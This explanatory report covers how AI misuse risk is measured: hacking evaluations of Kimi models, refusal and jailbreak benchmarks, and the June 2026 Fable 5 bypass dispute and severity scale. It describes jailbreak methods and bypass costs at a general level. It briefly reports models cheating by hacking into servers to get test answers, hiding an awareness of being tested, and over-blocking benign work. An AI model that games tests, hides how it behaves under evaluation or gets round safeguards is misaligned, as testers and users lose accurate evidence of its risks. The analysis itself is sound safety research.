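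Studies done on a computer show much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. However, novices with and without models did about equally well on a long-form virology test. Models evidently improve novices' answers about a procedure much more than their ability to carry it out, so a developer who relied on written tests alone would probably overestimate u for biological weapons.

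Cybersecurity tests are closer to real attacks, because a model can run commands and carry out much of an attack itself. Testers can therefore learn a good deal by giving the model a target and seeing how far it gets.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

The British and American government testers used two such exercises for their July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3.

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn it into a working attack. All 41 tasks use flaws from after 2023. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from early ones such as crashing the program to the last, running any code the attacker chooses, which amounts to taking over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals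 in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 did not reach the last stage in any task, while UK AISI and CAISI found that the leading models reached it in 20 tasks on average.

The other exercise, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, starts after the attacker has gained a foothold, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June, reached step 11 and had also trailed K3 on ExploitBench, with 24%.

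K3 did, however, complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The most capable closed models completed it in six or seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

That single success may matter more than the average for judging danger, because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time. This figure calls for caution because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%, and because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A failed attempt there only used up tokens, but on a real network it might alert the victim.

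The assessment covered K3's safeguards much more briefly. UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards had not stopped the attempts, but they gave no refusal rate and reported no comparison with other models' safeguards. The finding therefore suggests that b is high for hacking requests, but not how high. The testers had switched off the safeguards around the American models to measure the models' full ability, so the scores compare what the models can do and are little guide to what an ordinary customer could have got from each of them that month.

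UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, they ran only some of their tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability has a wider margin of error than those for other models because it uses only ExploitBench, while the others use more tasks from more areas. A model judged this way would look weaker overall than it was if it was unusually bad at exploiting browser flaws.

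AISI's separate study of open-weight models shows that a model's measured hacking ability can depend heavily on the test. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short hacking tasks as well as longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, one of the long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell behind the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. AISI puts less weight on the long attacks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. An attacker might make up for poor planning by directing the model step by step, but would find missing skill harder to replace.

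Price also affects how dangerous a model is. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run at The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though repeated runs don't help if the model always stalls at the same step.

### Counting refusals

The most common measure of safeguards is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It is easy to collect, but it depends heavily on how testers word the requests and judge the answers.

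Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports the pilot of a benchmark for terrorist misuse. The London nonprofit graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 leading models to single questions with no follow-up. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and around a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

In another 15% of responses, the model opened with a refusal and then supplied the requested content anyway, which Tech Against Terrorism calls hedged compliance. A grader who checked only how each answer began would count these roughly 375 answers as refusals and report a refusal rate of 72% instead of 57%.

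Counting every failure to refuse as a success for the attacker would be the opposite error, because it would overstate the danger. If 57% of responses were full refusals, 43% were not, yet only about a third of responses gave usable help. So perhaps one in four of the responses that were not full refusals were of little use to an attacker.

When Tech Against Terrorism presented an identical request as research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. The same models would have scored better overall on a benchmark with more questions about explosives.

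Tech Against Terrorism treats its figures as minimums, because the pilot used only simple questions in English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list. A persistent attacker would presumably get more compliance. But the models tested also included two open ones whose safety training someone had deliberately removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. They raise the averages somewhat, so the averages describe any particular model poorly.

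### Measuring resistance to bypasses

Testers make harmful requests plainly, as an unsophisticated user would, then repeat them with jailbreaks, as someone trying to get around the safeguards would, and count the unsafe answers each time. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) made this comparison across a range of systems and kinds of harm, and found that the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% when jailbreaks were used.

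That modest-looking figure is an average over all the bypasses in the benchmark, including ones that hardly work, whereas a real attacker can choose the most effective ones. Every unsafe answer also counts equally toward the average. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of three small open-weight models, cautions that such scores measure whether an answer meets a grader's criterion rather than how much it could actually help someone do harm.

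Some testers measure instead how much work it takes to find a bypass. Xander Davies leads this kind of testing at AISI, where his team looks for universal bypasses. He summarised the results in a talk in December 2025. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that his team had broken every model it had tried, but that the time needed varied enormously:

- Between two models released six months apart, the time rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.
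- Within one model, a bypass took about 5 hours for the biological requests its developer had concentrated on, and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.
- Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours.

The second result explains how a company can report excellent safeguards while people online post embarrassing answers from the same model. The report and the posts may both be accurate but involve different kinds of request. The result also means that b can vary more between topics within one model than between two companies' models.

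Davies also compared resistance with general ability, using data from a public competition to break models. More capable models tended to resist slightly better, but the relationship was weak (R² = 0.097), with differences in ability accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the real improvements to targeted investment, such as separate filters and extra training. The competition gives little support to the hope people had when he started in the field, that smarter models would understand what was going on and become hard to trick, although the ability score came from a single science test that Davies calls flawed. A developer can't assume that b will fall as its models improve.

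Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The 10-minute result came from a public attack his team already knew, and a less skilled attacker might have needed days to break the other model. Once somebody publishes a universal bypass, everyone else needs only the time it takes to copy it.

FAR.AI measures safeguards by how much money it takes to break them with an automated toolkit, rather than how many hours it takes a team of experts. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions. A bypass counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field cost $58, and finding one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. A universal bypass for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 to find. FAR.AI found none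 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

Running the same attacks on every model is fairer than comparing companies' claims. The dollar amounts are less reliable than the ranking. They apply to an attacker who makes little effort and has FAR.AI's toolkit, and FAR.AI says that real expertise increased the number of universal bypasses tenfold for some models. A cost of $14,000 would not stop a criminal gang or a government, but the search would involve many suspicious requests, which gives the provider a chance to notice and ban the attacker.

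A model can do well on all of these tests by refusing nearly everything, so testers also need the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. Even when this rate is low, false alarms can outnumber correct blocks, because harmful requests are rare. If 10 requests in 100,000 are harmful, a filter that catches 99% of them and blocks 1% of the harmless ones will stop about 10 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its blocks will be mistakes. Making the filter stricter or looser reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a developer can reduce both only by making the filter better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

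### What survives a bypass

Testers usually turn the safeguards off to estimate u, the added chance of harm once an attempt gets through. That would be a mistake if bypassing the safeguards itself made the model's answers worse.

Early research suggested that bypassing a model's safeguards also made its answers less accurate. *The Jailbreak Tax* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to refuse harmless topics such as mathematics, then bypassed the refusals and checked the accuracy of the answers. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92%. These results suggested that an attacker who broke a model's safeguards might get confident but wrong answers, and that developers could regard this loss of accuracy as an extra layer of protection.

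Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the comparison with stronger models. The researchers, all at Anthropic, applied 28 bypasses to five Claude models and gave them five multiple-choice tests, mostly on biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Even with a bypass, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every test than Sonnet 4.5 without one.

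Part of the explanation is that bypasses are often complicated, and a weak model struggles to follow them while answering the question, whereas a stronger model can do both. The loss was also larger on questions that required more reasoning. Averaged across the models, it was 21.8% on the most demanding test and 12.0% on the least demanding.

A bypass that preserves the model's ability doesn't help an attacker whose request gets blocked, and Anthropic's filter stopped most of the bypasses nearly every time. Several of the more complicated ones got between 52% and 92% of a set of harmful biology requests through, but reduced the model's ability by about a third. The strongest attack got 92–100% of the requests past the filter and reduced Opus 4.6's test scores by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on bypasses making a model much less useful. The result is more credible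 because the opposite would have been more convenient for Anthropic to report.

It may not hold for all kinds of misuse. In a preliminary experiment in which Opus 4.6 carried out a task as an agent, a selection of the bypasses reduced its performance by 40% on average. Multi-step hacking is more like that experiment than like a biology quiz. For each bypass, Zhu and colleagues also kept the best result from ten ways of putting the question, which is a fair model of a persistent attacker but overstates how well a casual one would do.

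These results show that b and u are not independent, although the formula treats them as if they were. Let r be the share of a model's ability that remains after a bypass. For attempts that need a bypass, the expected number of harmful events becomes N × b × u × r. Because r rises with capability instead of reducing every model's total by the same proportion, it changes how models compare.

If two models have equally good safeguards but one has 20 times the u of the other, the more capable model would cause 20 times as many harmful events if r is left out. With r at 0.67 for the weaker model and 0.92 for the stronger, roughly the shares that Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 kept, it would cause about 27 times as many. This is only an illustration, because a 10% lower test score does not necessarily mean a 10% lower chance of harm. Still, a more capable model can do more harm and also loses less of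 its ability to a bypass, and Davies's results give little reason to expect its safeguards to improve by themselves.

Evaluators can address this by measuring u with the bypass in place, or by using the result with safeguards off as an upper limit. That limit may be far too high for weak models, but it is now close to what an attacker would get from the strongest models on factual questions.

### How the measurements go wrong

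Poor elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) gives an extreme example from SecEval, a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge. The test limited each answer to five tokens, but the service running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so all 2,189 questions produced an error message. The scoring program searched the error messages for the letters A to D and gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

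Most under-elicitation is harder to spot. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. Someone who downloads a model can spend months doing that. A low capability score is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high score.

High scores can mislead too, if the model cheats. CSIS reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 to get the solutions to a hacking test. A score earned that way would not show that the models could solve the test's problems, though the break-in itself suggests hacking ability.

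A model that suspects it is being tested may refuse more often, which leads testers to underestimate b, or hold back its abilities, which leads them to underestimate u. Mythos Preview had such suspicions during Anthropic's tests without voicing them, which suggests that this is a practical concern. Testers can't correct for it by assuming that models always behave worse in real life. A model that believes everything is a simulation may be more willing to attack, and Mythos 5 had explained away the signs that its targets were real.

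A refusal score measures how a model responds to harmful questions, which is different from how dangerous the model is. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, a family of small open-weight models from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot. Their similar ranking does not mean that an attacker who got past their safeguards would get similar help from each.

Moonshot's next model shows that capability can rise sharply while refusal rates barely change. The company released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before, though neither model completed the hardest. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro refused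 none of the tasks and that AISI did not need a bypass. A successful attack cost about $42. K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks in July either, so a refusal score would have barely changed between the two models. In those five months, Moonshot's open-weight models had gone from well behind the leaders to level with a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to offer the public without filters.

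## What one bypass proves: the Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, the US government forced Fable 5 off the market after researchers found one way to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic and the Trump administration disagreed about how much a single failure shows about a model's safeguards and what harm that failure could cause.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government several times that the launch was coming and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Claims of bypasses began almost immediately, and a hacker who posts as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that Pliny had got past the model's own refusals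 but not the separate filters, and that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5.

Amazon's finding had far greater consequences. Researchers at Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models, found a bypass while testing Fable 5 and told Anthropic. According to sources familiar with Amazon cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a different account, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

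On Friday afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a source at the company. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. Shortly after 5pm, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a directive requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have either model. By 10pm both were offline for everyone. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

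Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks stalled. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

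### What Amazon got out of the model

*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris, gives the fullest outside account of Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers took open-source programs with publicly known flaws and added new code containing flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then turned its output, by hand and in several steps, into scripts that tested the repairs. In one case, according to Anthropic, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

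Moussouris thinks this was not a bypass. Programmers need a model that will repair a file, explain the repair and check that it works, and she calls this the most valuable thing AI can do for defence. She has strong credentials, including a seat on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. But Anthropic asked her to read the report, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it, so others could not check her assessment.

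Whether she is right depends on what the filters were supposed to stop. Anthropic published a list in July that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the filters should always block.
- High-risk uses, including developing exploits and finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. The filters should block these too.
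- Low-risk uses, including finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic would like to allow these but blocks a large fraction as a precaution.
- Benign uses, including repairing simple or already identified flaws, which the filters block only by mistake.

On this list, most of what Amazon obtained was benign or low-risk. The one demonstration of an exploit is harder to classify, since developing exploits is a high-risk use. Anthropic did not address this difficulty when it said the technique "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work". Still, the lapse provided very little extra capability, since every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

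### Three capabilities to weigh

People who called the bypass trivial and people who called it alarming were often weighing different capabilities.

The most modest is what Amazon's researchers actually obtained, which was a handful of repaired flaws and one demonstration.

The same technique could matter more when used on other code. Fable 5 understands software better than its predecessors, so a request to repair a program might lead it to find a subtle flaw that no weaker model would notice. An attacker could then work backwards from the repair to build an exploit. Anthropic accepts that attackers sometimes do this, and that a bypass would be serious if it let Fable 5 reliably find flaws that no other model can.

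The largest is everything the model can do with its cybersecurity safeguards off, as it runs in Mythos 5. That includes finding unknown flaws and linking them into a complete attack without human help. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, argued in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Amazon's technique fell far short of this. Nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have it find every security bug, he said, and Amazon did not claim otherwise.

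### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic made its case on the night of the shutdown, in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and filled in the evidence when the model returned. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Amazon's technique led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and to demonstrate one.
2. Weaker models that anyone can use identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration.
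3. A bypass is dangerous only if it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere.
4. So this bypass exposed nothing dangerous and did not justify withdrawing the model.

The evidence for the second premise is good. Anthropic named the models it had tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, so a rival or a government tester with Amazon's examples could repeat the comparison. The third premise is also reasonable as a general test of harm.

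The conclusion is true of what Amazon obtained, but that does not make it true of everything the technique could obtain. Amazon used flaws that were already public or that its own staff had planted. These were easy enough for weaker models to find, so they could not show whether Fable 5 would find more than Opus 4.8 on harder code. Anthropic needed a result on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, but its published comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report.

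### The administration's argument

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, gave the administration's side in a post that Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports at length. An unnamed official supplied another part of it to Axios. Put together, their remarks make this argument:

1. The safeguards are all that separates Fable 5's users from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.
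2. No other public model has abilities at that level.
3. Amazon got past the safeguards.
4. When a barrier in front of such abilities fails, the failure is serious, whatever came through on that occasion.
5. So Anthropic had to repair the barrier or withdraw the model.

Anthropic can hardly dispute the first two premises, since it said much the same in its launch post. They are also a reply to the many defenders of Anthropic who complained that the government was ignoring similar bypasses in other models. The official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. In the terms used earlier, the same rise in b matters more for a model with a higher u.

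The third premise is much weaker, because it treats the safeguards as a single barrier. Fable 5's filters screen each request, and Anthropic had deliberately set them to block many that were probably harmless. Someone can get one of those requests through and be no closer to a working attack on a bank. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes Sacks's complaint that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety, but Sacks offered no evidence that the technique got any more dangerous request through.

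Such evidence may exist. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to check Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded that the guardrails could be stripped away. If the agency meant all of them, the administration was right to be alarmed. But Anthropic reports that CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both findings could be true if the NSA meant only that some bypass existed, which nobody disputed.

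### The bear and the cage

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz sided firmly with Anthropic in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, but he also summarized the opposing view with an analogy. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, the lack of harm isn't reassuring, because the bear still got out. Mowshowitz said he would accept that reasoning in many other AI safety cases, but he rejected it here because he thought the model had done what its makers intended.

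The comparison assumes that the bear is either in its cage or out of it. A bear that has pushed a paw between the bars and reached the flowers is still in its cage. Amazon had shown that Fable 5's safeguards had a gap of this kind, and the developer certainly needed to find out how wide it was.

Mowshowitz proposed an experiment to measure how much the bypass would help attackers. Testers would take valuable real software containing an unrepaired flaw that Mythos was able to find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were not. People who did not know where the flaw was would then try to exploit the software, some using Fable 5 with Amazon's technique and others using the weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did better, Sacks would have been right that the bypass was serious, and if it did not, the technique would offer attackers nothing new.

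This is the right experiment because it tests what capability an attacker could obtain with the technique, which neither argument addresses. It would need a fair number of flaws and equally skilled attackers in each group, since one success or failure could easily be luck. The result would apply only to this technique. But Anthropic and the government had the models, the software and eighteen days of controls to run the experiment, and Anthropic's account of those weeks describes no such trial.

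### What a narrow bypass says about a universal one

Even a harmless bypass might be a sign of worse ones. Officials could reasonably have thought that if Amazon got past the filters within three days, someone else would soon find a universal bypass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much Amazon's bypass should raise the probability of a universal one. The numbers used here to illustrate the rule are invented.

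Let U be the claim that a skilled team could find a universal bypass of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within a month. Suppose an official gives U a 10% chance before hearing from Amazon. Suppose also that a narrow bypass would turn up in the first week with a probability of 95% if U is true, and 80% if U is false, because people find narrow bypasses in nearly every model. Then:

P(U, given a narrow bypass) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.117

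The estimate rises from 10% to about 12%. The news hardly matters, because it was likely to arrive either way.

The result would be very different if narrow bypasses were rare in well-protected models. If the chance of seeing one when U is false were 10% instead of 80%, the same calculation would give 51%. So the official needs to know how common narrow bypasses are, and the evidence is that they are very common. Davies's team at AISI had broken every model it tried. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the testing group 0DIN tried bypasses it already knew about on Fable 5, and 11 of them worked on the first day. That is a minimum, because the shutdown cut the testing short. The equivalent figures were 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, so Fable 5 was much harder to bypass than its predecessors but far from immune. These counts don't separate trivial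 bypasses from serious ones, but finding another bypass in Fable 5 is unsurprising when 11 were already known.

Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), was also available that week and gave officials more reason to worry about a universal bypass than Amazon's report did. Anthropic reported that outside hackers, offered rewards, had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass and found none, but that AISI had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". If such progress is five times as likely when U is true as when it is false, it alone would raise a 10% estimate of U's probability to 36%, though the hackers' failed search would lower that figure.

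In the first calculation, the expected harm from a universal bypass grows by about a sixth, however terrible that harm would be. Even with a model this capable, an increase of that size should change a decision only if the safety margin was already thin. A government that accepted the risk on Tuesday had little reason to reverse itself on Friday. But parts of the government may never have accepted it. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's bypass added little to the case of officials who thought the release was a mistake from the start.

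### Would the same standard halt every release?

Anthropic warned that recalling models over a narrow bypass "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". This is largely right, because if every model has narrow bypasses, a rule against them would keep every model off the market. Some officials apparently wanted such a rule, since Herrera and Nolan mention press accounts of demands for guardrails that nobody could bypass.

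The administration's stated position was narrower, however. It applied only to models at or above the level of Mythos, which excluded everything else on sale in June 2026. A halt to all releases would therefore have come gradually, as each company's new models reached that level.

Sacks also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Requiring companies to fix known bypasses is quite different from requiring them to have none, and they can meet the first requirement. Anthropic fixed this one in under three weeks, and the government let Fable 5 return even though Anthropic still said no model could be completely immune. But nobody can train and test a new filter in 90 minutes, so on 12 June the demand was in practice an order to withdraw. Anthropic's warning was a fair criticism of that order, but a less fair description of the rule the administration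 said it wanted or the one it eventually applied.

### What stricter filters cost

Fable 5's over-blocking had already annoyed the people whose requests the filters were supposed to allow, and security workers joked about it on launch day. Anthropic had accepted the over-blocking so that it could release the model's other abilities early.

Moussouris predicted that nobody could remove the behaviour in Amazon's report without making the model worse at defence. The new filter shows she was wrong that the behaviour could not be blocked, but she was right that blocking it would make the model worse at defence. The filter's benefit is less clear, because blocked requests in Anthropic's apps still go to Opus 4.8, so a user who tries Amazon's technique on Amazon's examples may get much the same help as before. The filter improves security only if the technique could have reached flaws that Opus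 4.8 cannot, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether it could.

Defenders were harmed much more while the model was gone. Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the directive. It had more than 40 signatories by Sunday 14 June and nearly 150 two days later, when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and the computer scientist Paul Vixie. They argued that the government had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", and that attackers could still get the same capability from other American models or Chinese ones.

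The many senior signatories were well placed to judge what defenders had lost, so their letter is good evidence on that point. It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself than the number of names suggests, because Moussouris, who signed it and had read Amazon's report, wrote that her colleagues hadn't yet seen the report. The signatories' claim that there was no real risk also depends on the same comparison as Anthropic's, so it has the same gap.

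Anthropic later showed in biology that a developer can sometimes reduce over-blocking without simply loosening the filter. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it thought the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. By August it had rewritten the rules with expert advice and retrained the filter. Anthropic found that the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Users could now ask about symptoms or laboratory results, but the filter still redirected questions on virology and toxicology. Anthropic checked that the filter would "still generally trigger" on dangerous material but gave no figure for what it missed, so outsiders have much less evidence about any loss in protection than about the gain in convenience.

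### Whether the process was fair

The complaints about how the administration acted should be judged separately from whether the product is dangerous, because a government can be right about a danger and still treat a company unfairly.

The objections to the directive are serious. Anthropic said that the directive did not explain the security concern, and that officials had described the bypass to it only verbally. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground", since it relied on powers never designed for AI systems that people use over the internet. The administration had also clashed with Anthropic earlier in the year, labelling it a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Sacks denied that the directive was connected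 to that dispute.

The directive also covered more than the bypass could justify. Mythos 5 was already running without cybersecurity filters for users the government knew about, so bypassing Fable 5's filters was no reason to take it away from them. Albergotti's source offered another reason, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the bypass, and Mowshowitz, citing *The Verge*, attributed the suspicion to confusion with an incident some weeks earlier. The controls also applied to Britain, whose testers had come closest to a universal bypass, and Mowshowitz relays a report that the administration refused Britain's request for an exemption.

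Anthropic's conduct is open to criticism too. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Mowshowitz partly agreed, despite his contempt for the technical case. He thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued afterwards, because a later request might have a better basis and companies should be in the habit of complying. This is sensible advice if the pause is short and the government then has to show its evidence, but the directive applied "until further notice" and gave Anthropic no assurance of either.

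Neither side objected to government power itself. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear process set out in law. The open letter's signatories asked for public rule-making and, as Defense One (2026) reported, for companies to have "appropriate time given to remediate". Such a rule could have given Anthropic time to repair the filter while investigators checked how broadly the technique worked.

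### What later tests found

The safeguards have held up fairly well since. FAR.AI's automated attacks found no universal bypass for Fable 5. When Anthropic launched the next version, it reported in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it had seen no evidence of a critical-severity bypass for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5. "Critical" is the top level of a severity scale that Anthropic drafted after the dispute, so this does not rule out bypasses that are serious but not catastrophic. Anthropic also commissioned much of the testing, although two outside organisations and the security company Gray Swan carried out part of it.

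Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Fable 5, which is why Anthropic says it still blocks a broad range of requests as a precaution. Even so, users of Anthropic's coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filters than before, partly because Anthropic now lets the public use the model to find software flaws, though still not to write exploits for them. Customers can therefore ask Fable 5.1 for the kind of security review that Fable 5 refused to give Amazon's researchers in June.

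## Scoring how serious a bypass is

When Anthropic and the US government argued over the June bypass, which Amazon had found, they had no agreed way to grade its severity. Anthropic outlined a scale on 30 June, in the post announcing Fable 5's return, and published a fuller draft within days. It is drafting the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing.

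Developers need such a scale because they don't expect bypasses to end. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining bypasses are to find or how much an attacker would gain from them.

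### Four axes and five levels

Scorers rate each bypass on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon the bypass could cause harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
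| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One software flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

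Anthropic counts skill at hacking under capability gain and skill at prompting language models under ease of weaponization. Help that speeds up a professional hacker therefore scores higher on capability gain than help only a novice would value. Capability gain is also lower if the model produces many possible attacks and only an expert could tell which ones work, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

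The sum of the four scores determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, is CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

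If capability gain is zero, the bypass is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the sum sets the minimum level. Scorers may raise it, for example, because the bypass has already produced something grave, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, because no fix is likely soon, or because the bypass is worse in combination with others that remain open.

### The same finding in 2021 and today

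Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. Oracle gave the flaw 10.0 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws, because an attacker could exploit it easily over a network without logging in.

Suppose a bypass had led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could have found it. The capability gain would be high, so the scorers would go on to the other axes. A technique that found only this flaw would score zero for breadth, but the scorers could still raise its level because the discretionary rule covers critical flaws like Log4Shell.

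If a bypass led a model to find Log4Shell today, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner already detects it. The bypass would score CJS-0, even though the model would have done the same thing as one that found the flaw before scanners could detect it.

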